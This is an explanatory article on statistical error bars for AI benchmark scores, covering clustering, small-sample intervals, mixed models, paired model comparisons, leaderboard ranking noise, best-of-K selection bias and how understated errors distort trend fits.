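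For groups of equal size m with correlation ρ, a shortcut is to multiply the variance for independent items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 3 here. The 200 items therefore carry as much information as about 67 independent ones.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column is the correlation that would produce the ratio if all the groups on a benchmark were the same size.

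| Benchmark | Items and groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 in 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 in 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 in 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has the largest ratio because its groups are large, with about 16 questions each, and scores within a group are strongly correlated. RACE-H is also a reading test, but clustering hardly changes its error bar. An auditor therefore has to compute the correction from the groups rather than guess it from the type of benchmark.

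Repeated runs of the same item also form a cluster. On the mostly all-or-nothing benchmark, the correlation between two runs of the same item is 0.16/0.21 = 0.76. With five runs, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.76 = 4.05 times what the pooled formula gives. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 1.4 points by √4.05 gives 2.9 points, which matches the result of averaging within items first.

Clustering the standard error by passage matters only if the claim extends to new passages. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the passages are fixed, so the within-item formula applies even when several questions share a passage.

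### Small benchmarks

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few items, and worst when the score is near 0% or 100%. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a score that is high by luck gets an error bar that is too narrow.

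Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. Bootstrap intervals, like the usual ones, contained the true accuracy less often than their stated coverage. Other methods achieved the same coverage as these two with narrower intervals.

Much of the failure occurs because the usual interval has zero width when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every number of correct answers from 0 to n, and the chance of one of these two results is therefore 2/(n + 1). This means the interval's average coverage can't exceed 50% with three items, 82% with ten or 94% with 30, whatever the stated confidence level. With 100 items the limit is 98%, but the exact average is about 92%. Zero-width intervals account for about two-thirds of that shortfall from 95%.

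Coverage also depends on the model's true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual interval's exact coverage is 94% when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 88% when it is 95%. The interval is therefore least reliable on benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It contains every accuracy θ that satisfies

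|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all accuracies as equally likely. Updating it with the data gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct answers and 1 + wrong answers. The range between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy if one accepts the prior.

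| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Uniform-prior Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 47.8% to 85.4% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 140 of 200 | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.3% to 75.9% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

When a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width. A model with a true accuracy of 84% would get 20 out of 20 about 3% of the time, so the data can't rule out accuracies well above 84%. The bootstrap also gives zero width, because every resample of 20 correct answers contains 20 correct answers. Bowyer and colleagues plotted intervals for a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, and some of those from the usual formula had zero width or extended outside the range from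 0 to 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often described as exact, guarantees at least 95% coverage. For a score of 20 out of 20, its lower end is slightly lower, at 83.2%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary.

Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. They also drew true accuracies from narrower distributions, such as one centred near 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but this problem faded quickly as the number of items grew. For a single score, the choice between Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly matters, as the table shows, and the Wilson interval has the advantage of needing no prior.

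Clustering makes the small-sample problem worse because the number of groups limits the precision. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with 2 to 60 groups of five questions each. On the smaller benchmarks, intervals from Miller's clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. The interval of 59% to 81% in the earlier example is based on 40 groups, so it is probably a little too narrow.

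Some metrics, such as the F1 score, are not averages. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Miller's formulas don't apply to it, and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues instead put a Bayesian model on the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which F1 is calculated.

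### Generalized linear mixed models

*Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on statistical methods, calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because established regression models can handle nearly all variations on the problem. Keller and colleagues use one such model, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the abilities of many AI models and the difficulties of many items at the same time.

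*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, writes out a GLMM for language models that answered yes/no questions about 200 papers:

log-odds of the outcome = baseline + effect of the AI model + effect of the question + effect of the paper

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 0.85 at 70%. Adding effects on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1, so the method avoids intervals like the one that ended at 104.6%.

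The AI models and questions have fixed effects, meaning that each one gets its own number. The papers have random effects, which the analysts treat as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation estimated from the data. The error bar therefore covers the uncertainty in extending the results to other papers like these 200, but not to other questions. An error bar for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider set of items that a benchmark represents, requires random effects for the items.

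After fitting the model, the analyst converts the log-odds back into an accuracy by averaging over the whole distribution of items. Converting only the AI model's own effect would give its accuracy on an item of average difficulty. Suppose an AI model's log-odds on an average item are 1 and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2. The AI model solves the average item 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is only about 65%, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

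Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to simulated data and to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST shows the intervals for GPQA-Diamond by method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average of one result per question gave valid intervals, but they were the widest. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further, while the scores hardly changed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary.

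The GLMM's extra precision comes from additional assumptions. The analyst assumes that item difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one, and in the basic version assumes that an item is equally hard for every AI model apart from differences in general ability. Results must also be independent once the GLMM has accounted for these effects. If several items share a passage, the analyst needs to add a random effect for passages, or the intervals will be too narrow, as they are with the ordinary formula.

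NIST says that GLMMs give similar scores with less uncertainty when they are "well specified", and that they offer some ways to check their assumptions. One check is to plot the estimated item effects. On GPQA-Diamond, the 22 models found chemistry questions harder than physics and biology questions, which suggests that a single normal distribution only approximates the item effects. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties.

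A GLMM also splits the variance into between-item and within-item parts. In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about small tables of data and a set about whether logical arguments are valid. The table questions differed more from one another than the logic questions did, but results on each table question were more consistent from run to run. Reruns would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

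Random effects can also account for repeated measurements of the same item. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt a random effect because the same prompts recurred across runs and test conditions, such as with and without web search. It reported the effects on accuracy as odds ratios, which an auditor must convert before comparing them with differences in percentage points.

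### HiBayES for nested agent evaluations

Agent evaluations often have few tasks because each attempt is expensive. They also often have several levels of grouping, with runs belonging to tasks, tasks to categories, and categories to broader domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that fits Bayesian versions of the models described above to such data, with a distribution at each level.

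The main benefit with few data points is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the average of similar groups. Suppose an agent solves nine of ten tasks in one category. Its average over all categories is 60%, and the true success rates of categories vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance alone gives a ten-task score a standard error of about 15.5 points. The category's own result then gets a weight of

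10² / (10² + 15.5²) = 0.29

and the pooled estimate is 60% + 0.29 × 30 = 69%. The uncertainty falls from 15.5 to 8.4 points if the average and the spread of the categories are known. This gain depends on the assumption that the categories resemble one another. If the agent really is exceptional at this kind of task, partial pooling will underestimate it.

The framework's treatment of repeated runs is useful for agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and planned ten attempts per task. For most tasks the success rate was 0 or 1. They compared an ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. The beta-binomial model did better on a standard estimate of how well each would predict new data. It multiplies the variance of K runs by 1 + (K − 1)ρ,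 where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. The same factor applies to clustered items.

Luettgau and colleagues' argument that the usual standard errors are too narrow is weaker than it looks, because they compare bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items, HiBayES gives 47% with an interval from 44% to 49%, while an ordinary 95% interval would run from 44% to 50%. On 6,768 reasoning items, both methods give an interval from 83% to 85%. With this much data and no repeated runs, the more complex model barely changes the intervals for each domain.

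The overall score changes because the two methods estimate different quantities. Averaging all the items gives about 78%, since most of them test reasoning, the higher-scoring domain. HiBayES gives the midpoint of the two domain scores, about 65%. The 78% figure is the correct average if every item should count equally, although Luettgau and colleagues call it an overestimate.

With little data, the auditor also has to check the priors. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, while the two domain estimates differ by about 1.8. Thousands of items outweigh such a prior, but 20 would not. If the spread really were 0.1, the data from a group of 20 items with a score near 50% would get only 5% of the weight in that group's estimate, and the rest would go to the average of the other groups.

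Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but they support this with worked cases, not a simulation of coverage. The best evidence comes from Bowyer and colleagues, whose successful model for grouped questions was also beta-binomial. It worked in their simulations even with two groups of five, though again the true values came from the distribution that the model assumed.

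### When only the score and the number of items are public

Many developers publish a score p and the number of items n but no item-level results. An auditor can still bound the standard error. If each item is marked between 0 and 1, the variance between items can't exceed p(1 − p), so the standard error for independent items is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), apart from small-sample effects. When each item is run once and marked only right or wrong, this maximum is also the exact standard error for generalized accuracy.

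With partial credit, the true standard error can be much smaller than the right-or-wrong formula gives. If half of 200 items score 0.6 and half score 0.8, the standard error is 0.7 points, but the formula gives 3.2. Miller found that Meta used this formula for all the scores in its Llama 3 report, including those with partial credit, which made some intervals too wide. Meta also ignored clustering in reading tests, which probably made other intervals too narrow.

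For a score of 70% on 200 items, the limits for generalized accuracy are:

| What the auditor knows about the data | Lowest possible SE | Highest possible SE |
|---|---|---|
| One run, right-or-wrong marks, independent items | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Five runs, right-or-wrong marks, independent items | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Partial credit, independent items | 0 | 3.2 points |
| One run, right-or-wrong marks, groups of five with correlation between 0 and 1 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |

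For benchmark accuracy with K runs, the standard error lies between 0 and √(p(1 − p)/(nK)), or 1.4 points in the five-run case.

These limits can be used to detect a mislabelled error bar. If a developer reports 70% ± 1 point for a single run of 200 independent right-or-wrong items, the 1 point can't be an ordinary standard error for generalized accuracy. It must cover a narrower kind of uncertainty, come from a statistical model with further assumptions, or be wrong.

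If a paper doesn't report the number of runs, the auditor can check whether a single run could have produced the score. A single run on 200 right-or-wrong items can only score a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so a reported 70.3% must come from several runs, partial credit or a different number of items. For a small benchmark with one run, the auditor can multiply the score by the number of items to recover the number of correct answers, then compute a Wilson interval.

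The effect of grouping is harder to bound. If we know only that some items share a source, the correct standard error could be anywhere from the ordinary value to several times as much. The benchmark's documentation often gives the number of groups. If the groups are equal in size, the correct standard error is at most the ordinary one multiplied by the square root of the number of items per group. None of these limits include prompt or judge variance.

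## Comparing models when error bars are too narrow

To decide whether one model beats another, analysts usually divide the gap between the models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They call the result z and treat the gap as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the models were equally good, z would be that far from zero only 5% of the time, provided the standard error is correct.

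### False alarms

Suppose the true standard error is c times the reported one. For two equally good models, the gap passes the test whenever a standard normal variable falls more than 1.96/c from zero. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the false-alarm rate is:

2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/c))

| True SE divided by reported SE (c) | False-alarm rate of a "5%" test | Reported z needed for a real 5% test |
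|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 2.94 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.92 |
| 3 | 51% | 5.88 |

An error bar that is two-thirds of the correct width therefore almost quadruples the false alarms. In practice, error bars can be too narrow by a factor of about 2, as with the pooled runs on programming problems, or about 3, as with the shared passages on DROP.

Those factors apply to the error bars of single scores. To use the table to compare two models, the auditor needs the factor for the gap between their scores, which may be smaller because some errors affect both models equally.

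### The standard error of a difference

If two models answer different items, their errors are independent and the variances add:

SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If they answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the gap nearly unchanged. Miller gives the paired version, where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items:

SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

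If model A scores 70% and model B scores 74% on a 500-item benchmark, their standard errors are 2.05 and 1.96 points. The unpaired formula gives the gap a standard error of 2.8 points, so z = 4/2.8 = 1.4, which is not significant at the 5% level. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6 across items, the paired standard error is 1.8 points and z = 2.2, so the gap is significant. Its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points.

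The precision comes from the items on which the models agree, because these don't affect the difference in scores. With a correlation of 0.6, both models solve about 319 items and both fail about 99. Of the other 82, B alone solves 51 and A alone solves 31. If the models were equally good, each of these 82 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √82, or about 9 items, which is 1.8% of 500. The observed difference is 20 items.

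An auditor who has only the published scores doesn't know r, but can work out how large it would have to be for the gap to be significant, which here is above about 0.48. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and recommends a paired analysis wherever item results allow it. He illustrates this with two invented models. One leads on two of three benchmarks, but the only significant difference is the other model's 2.5-point lead on the third.

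Testing both models on the same items also limits the harm from a rerun-only interval. In the made-up benchmark of 200 items, the standard error for new items was twice that for reruns. For the gap between two such models with a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 2.9 points for new items and 2.2 for reruns, a ratio of only 1.3. This lowers the false-alarm rate from 33% to 13%.

Pairing doesn't remove errors that affect the models differently, such as how well the harness suits each one, and it doesn't make clustered items independent. If the 500 items came in groups of five and the item-by-item differences had a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the paired standard error would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 points and z would fall to 1.3.

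### Overlapping error bars

Readers of a chart often skip this calculation and check whether the error bars overlap, which can mislead them in either direction. If two scores have the same standard error, bars of one standard error just touch when the gap between the scores is 2 standard errors, and 95% intervals just touch when it is 3.92. The table gives the p-value for each of these gaps, which is the chance of a gap at least that large between equally good models.

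| Bars that just touch | Different items | Same items, correlation 0.6 | Different items, reported SEs half the true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.17 |

When two models are scored on different items, a gap between their one-standard-error bars is weak evidence that they differ. Overlapping 95% intervals can still accompany a significant difference. In the example of 70% against 74%, the 95% intervals run from 66.0% to 74.0% and from 70.2% to 77.8%. They overlap by almost 4 points, although the paired test finds a difference.

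*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* opens with a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner. The error bars show one standard error, and they overlap once Arawjo widens them to 95% confidence intervals. His correction removes the false impression of certainty, but the overlap doesn't show that the models are tied. If the models answered the same questions, only the paired difference between their scores can show whether one is better.

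Arawjo suggests that the strictness of 95% intervals may be warranted because benchmarks measure ability imperfectly. But this strictness is a poor substitute for getting the standard error right, because it disappears if the reported errors are half the true size, as the last column shows.

### Rankings

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, a correct test at the 5% level would still flag 2.25 pairs as significantly different on average. If the reported standard errors were half their true size, the test would flag about 15.

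Someone who scans the table and reports the most striking gap has in effect made all 45 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, it raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.3. The 4-point lead in the earlier example would no longer be significant, because its paired standard error of 1.8 points means the lead would have to reach 5.9 points. If the analyst had chosen that one pair before seeing the scores, the result would need no correction.

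A model's rank is an estimate, and it can change a lot when models have similar scores. Messing cites a study in which minor changes to the order of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The published intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 15 for the difference, so the 17-point gap has a z-score of only 1.1.

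LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, and it means that a difference of several places on this leaderboard can be noise.

LMArena now prints a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number whose whole interval lies below it. Requiring 95% intervals not to overlap is a strict test for any one pair of models, which partly makes up for the number of pairs compared. But if the intervals are too narrow, the spread will be too small.

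### The best of K variants

Developers can also test several variants of a model and publish only the highest score. Even if all K variants are equally good, the winner's score will probably be too high, because the developer selected it partly for its luck. The expected inflation is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise that differs between variants, and the first factor is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. That maximum is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

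On the 500-item benchmark, 27 equally good variants with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors would have an expected best score of about 74%. The usual 95% interval around the best score would contain 70% only about half the time, because all 27 errors would have to stay below 1.96 standard errors, and 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. Variants that answer the same items have positively correlated errors, which makes the best score less inflated. With a correlation of 0.6, the expected best score is 72.6%. Closely related variants would probably have a higher correlation and an even less inflated best score.

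On Chatbot Arena, some developers could test variants of their models privately and then decide which to publish. Singh and colleagues learned of this from the organisers. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They couldn't see those variants' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained.

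The paper's simulation of the possible gain is less useful. It gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena rightly objects that the original plot drew scores from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. The simulated variants also include real differences in quality, and picking a better model is not a statistical error. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On this Elo-type scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of decided votes, and a 50-point lead to 57%.

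Messing estimated the gain from noise alone by resampling his 4,676 Arena matches, with a median of 163 per model. He then projected the gain to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site.

| How the matches are scored | Expected gain at K = 27, in the sample | Expected gain at K = 27, with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One language-model judge with one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
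| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

His figure for human votes agrees closely with LMArena's. A gain of 10 points at K = 27 implies a σ of about 5. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, that σ gives an inflation of about 12 points. Two analyses by parties with different interests therefore put the bias at roughly 10 points, far below the simulated 50 or 100.

Messing's discussion is misleading when it says that 27 variants inflate Chatbot Arena scores by 56 points, because that figure is for a single automated judge on a small sample and the live site uses human votes. The result matters more for benchmarks that use such a judge. More matches reduce the voting noise but not the noise from the judge and prompt, so the gain falls only from 56 to 41 points. That figure assumes the developer can choose the judge and prompt as well as the variant. A developer who must use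 a fixed configuration would gain less, because a judge's general leniency raises every variant's score equally.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, say only a few preferred companies knew about private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for.

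A score based only on votes cast after the selection avoids the statistical problem, because those votes played no part in the selection. LMArena promised in its reply that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The site, now called Arena, still allows several variants, according to its policy page *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. If the score combines old and new votes, some bias remains. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 11 points would fall to about 7.

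### Dropping a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested Arena rankings by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every possible set, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search may miss some.

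In a historical set of 57,477 human votes, removing just two (about 0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have a large influence on the ranking because the formula assigns them a very low probability.

The finding mostly shows that the top two models were tied, rather than that the leaderboard is defective. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing that many votes at random typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so the original gap must have been smaller than that. Any reasonable error bar would have shown that the order of the two models was unknown.

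Other datasets support this reading. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team, a smaller share than in every language-model dataset except the one with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Changing the top model on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert raters and better prompts explain the difference. MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are more stable when scores are further apart.

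A confidence interval describes the effect of random variation, while this test shows whether a conclusion depends on a few particular votes, which someone can then inspect for mistakes. Ranks based on confidence intervals were more robust but still sensitive to removing votes. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes changed the set of models tied for first place. Huang and colleagues also point out that one person may cast several votes, which violates the independence that the site's bootstrap assumes and could make its intervals too narrow.

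### Decisions with a threshold

Evaluators sometimes compare a model with a fixed threshold instead of another model. For example, a developer might require extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. Suppose a model completes 42 of 100. With a standard error of 4.9 points, the 95% interval runs from 32% to 52%, so the evaluators can't rule out that the model has reached 50% on tasks of this kind. If an interval that included only the variation between reruns were half as wide, it would run from 37% to 47%, and the model would appear to be safely below the threshold.

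With a correct error bar, a rule that clears any model whose interval lies entirely below 50% will wrongly clear a model whose true rate is exactly 50% in 2.5% of cases. This rises to 16% if the true standard error is twice the reported one, and to 26% if it is three times as large.

Errors don't cancel in such a comparison, because a judge who is too strict lowers the model's score and there is no second score to fall with it. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that included judges and prompts were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the ordinary ones. If evaluations of dangerous capabilities understated their standard errors by as much, the rule would wrongly clear a borderline model 18% to 28% of the time. Messing measured safe answers and political affinity, so this range is only an illustration.

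Intervals that are too narrow can cause false alarms or missed ones, depending on the developer's rule for acting. If the developer acts only when the whole interval is above the threshold, narrow intervals cause false alarms, and widening them delays action. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test whether they must show that a model is below the threshold or above it.

### The smallest detectable difference

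A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because the benchmark may be too small to detect it. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Analysts conventionally aim for 80% power, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

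The next table applies this to two models that each score about 70%, with one run per item.

| Items | Smallest detectable gap, different items | Smallest detectable gap, same items and correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 200 | 12.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 500 | 8.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |

In the example of 70% against 74%, the paired test would detect a true gap of 4 points only 61% of the time, and the unpaired test only 29% of the time. A nonsignificant result on a benchmark of 100 or 200 items is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equal.

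Miller gives a formula for the number of items n needed to detect a gap δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' true success rates. The other terms are each model's average variance between runs, divided by its number of runs per item. In his example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no variation between runs, so detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 items. He therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items.

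That advice is optimistic for models whose answers vary between attempts. If each model has a run variance of 1/6, the value Miller uses elsewhere, the requirement rises to about 3,900 items with a single run per item. He finds that, with 198 items, going from one run per item to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5.

If the standard error is understated, these plans overestimate a benchmark's ability to detect differences between models. If the true standard error is twice the one in the formula, a benchmark designed to detect 5-point differences can detect only differences of 10 points or more, and evaluators would need four times as many items to detect 5-point differences. If the missing error comes from the harness or the judge, adding items may not make 5-point differences detectable.

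Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose model B is truly 2 points better, and the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points. The test will find B significantly better only about 20% of the time, when the measured gap exceeds 3.5 points. Each of those results overstates the true gap by at least 1.5 points, even though the error bar is correct.

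## How fit statistics depend on the error bars

A trend line or an index is based on dozens of scores. Some fit statistics use every score's error bar and others use none, so an auditor has to find out which kind supports the claim to know how a wrong error bar would affect it.

### Weighted least squares

An analyst who has an error bar for each score can fit a trend by weighted least squares. *Interpreting the results of a Least Squares Fit*, a guide for physics students, explains that this method finds the line that minimises chi-squared. Chi-squared divides each residual by the score's standard error before squaring, so each squared residual is weighted by 1/SE². One score with a standard error of 1 point therefore counts as much as nine scores with standard errors of 3 points.

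Suppose five models came out a year apart, and each score has a true standard error of 3 points. The developer of the newest model reports a standard error of 1 point, perhaps because it includes only the variation between reruns.

| Reported SE of the newest score | Reported SE of the slope | Actual SE of the slope | Rise of the line at the newest model if its score is 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
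| 3 points (correct) | 0.95 points a year | 0.95 points a year | 1.8 points |
| 1 point | 0.64 points a year | 1.08 points a year | 2.8 points |

The wrong error bar reduces the slope's accuracy but makes it look more accurate. The slope's 95% interval contains the true value only 75% of the time. The line also passes so close to the newest score that a 3-point error in that score leaves a residual of only 0.2, too small to notice.

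If every error bar is too small by the same factor, a weighted fit still gives the same line, because the relative weights don't change. But the slope's standard error will be too small by that factor if the analyst computes it from the error bars alone. Ordinary least squares weights all points equally and estimates the noise from the scatter around the line, so incorrect error bars affect neither the line nor the slope's standard error. However, it gives a poorly measured model as much weight as a well measured one.

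### Chi-squared, likelihood and AIC

Halving every error bar multiplies chi-squared by four. This matters most when an analyst compares two curves, for example to decide whether progress has accelerated.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 20 scores with standard errors of 3 points, then lets the slope change at a date chosen in advance. The bend reduces the sum of squared residuals by 22.5, and so chi-squared by 22.5/3² = 2.5. If the trend were straight, adding the bend would reduce chi-squared by at least this much 11% of the time. If the reported standard errors were 1.5 points instead, the same data and the same two curves would give a chi-squared reduction of 10 and a p-value of 0.002.

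The likelihood is the probability of the data under a given curve. With normal errors of known size, the log-likelihood is −χ²/2 plus a constant that is the same for both curves. Two common criteria for choosing between curves use the log-likelihood. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n, where n is the number of scores, so the penalty is 3.0 per parameter for 20 scores.

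| Reported SE | Fall in χ² | p-value | Likelihood ratio for the bend | Change in AIC | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.4 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| 3 points | 2.5 | 0.11 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 points | 10 | 0.002 | 148 | −8.0 | −7.0 |

With error bars of 3 points, AIC is nearly the same for the straight line and the bend, while BIC is slightly lower for the straight line. With error bars of 1.5 points, both are lower for the bend by a margin that most analysts would call strong. When the trend is straight and the error bars are correct, choosing the model with the lower AIC wrongly selects the bend 16% of the time, and choosing by BIC does so 8% of the time. If the reported error bars are half the correct size, these rates rise to 48% and 39%.

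If the analyst instead picks the date of the bend from ten candidates by looking at the data, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value of 0.002 to about 0.016 and the p-value of 0.11 to 1.

None of this applies if the analyst estimates the noise from the residuals. AIC is then n × ln(sum of squared residuals/n) plus twice the number of parameters, which doesn't involve the error bars. Papers often report "AIC" without specifying the version, and the code may be the only place to find out.

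The error bars also determine how many curves count as fitting equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied scaling laws, which predict a model's training performance from its size, data or computing power. On one synthetic dataset, they found two curves whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the scale of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach a given performance. In a least-squares fit with a chi-squared of 100, a 1% difference is 1 unit, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Halving the error bars would increase the difference to 4 units and the ratio to 7.4, and the analyst might then discard one curve without good reason.

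### The noise ceiling on R-squared

Ordinary R-squared has no error bars in its formula, but measurement noise limits how high it should be. The spread of observed scores across models combines real differences with independent noise. A perfect curve would predict all the real differences and leave the noise as residuals, so the expected ceiling is about:

1 − SE²/SD²

If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, a standard error of 2 points limits R² to about 1 − 4/25 = 0.84, and a standard error of 3 points limits it to about 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. When the models have different standard errors, the analyst replaces the squared standard error with the average of their squares.

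An R-squared above the ceiling has four likely explanations. One is chance, which has a large effect in small datasets. With an SD of 5, a standard error of 3 and a perfectly straight trend, R-squared would fall between roughly 0.4 and 0.9 in 90% of samples of ten models. With 100 models, the range would be about 0.56 to 0.72.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons. Their index predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R-squared of 0.85. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97 on its own, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. They suggest that the small number of models may explain the higher figure, and they are probably right.

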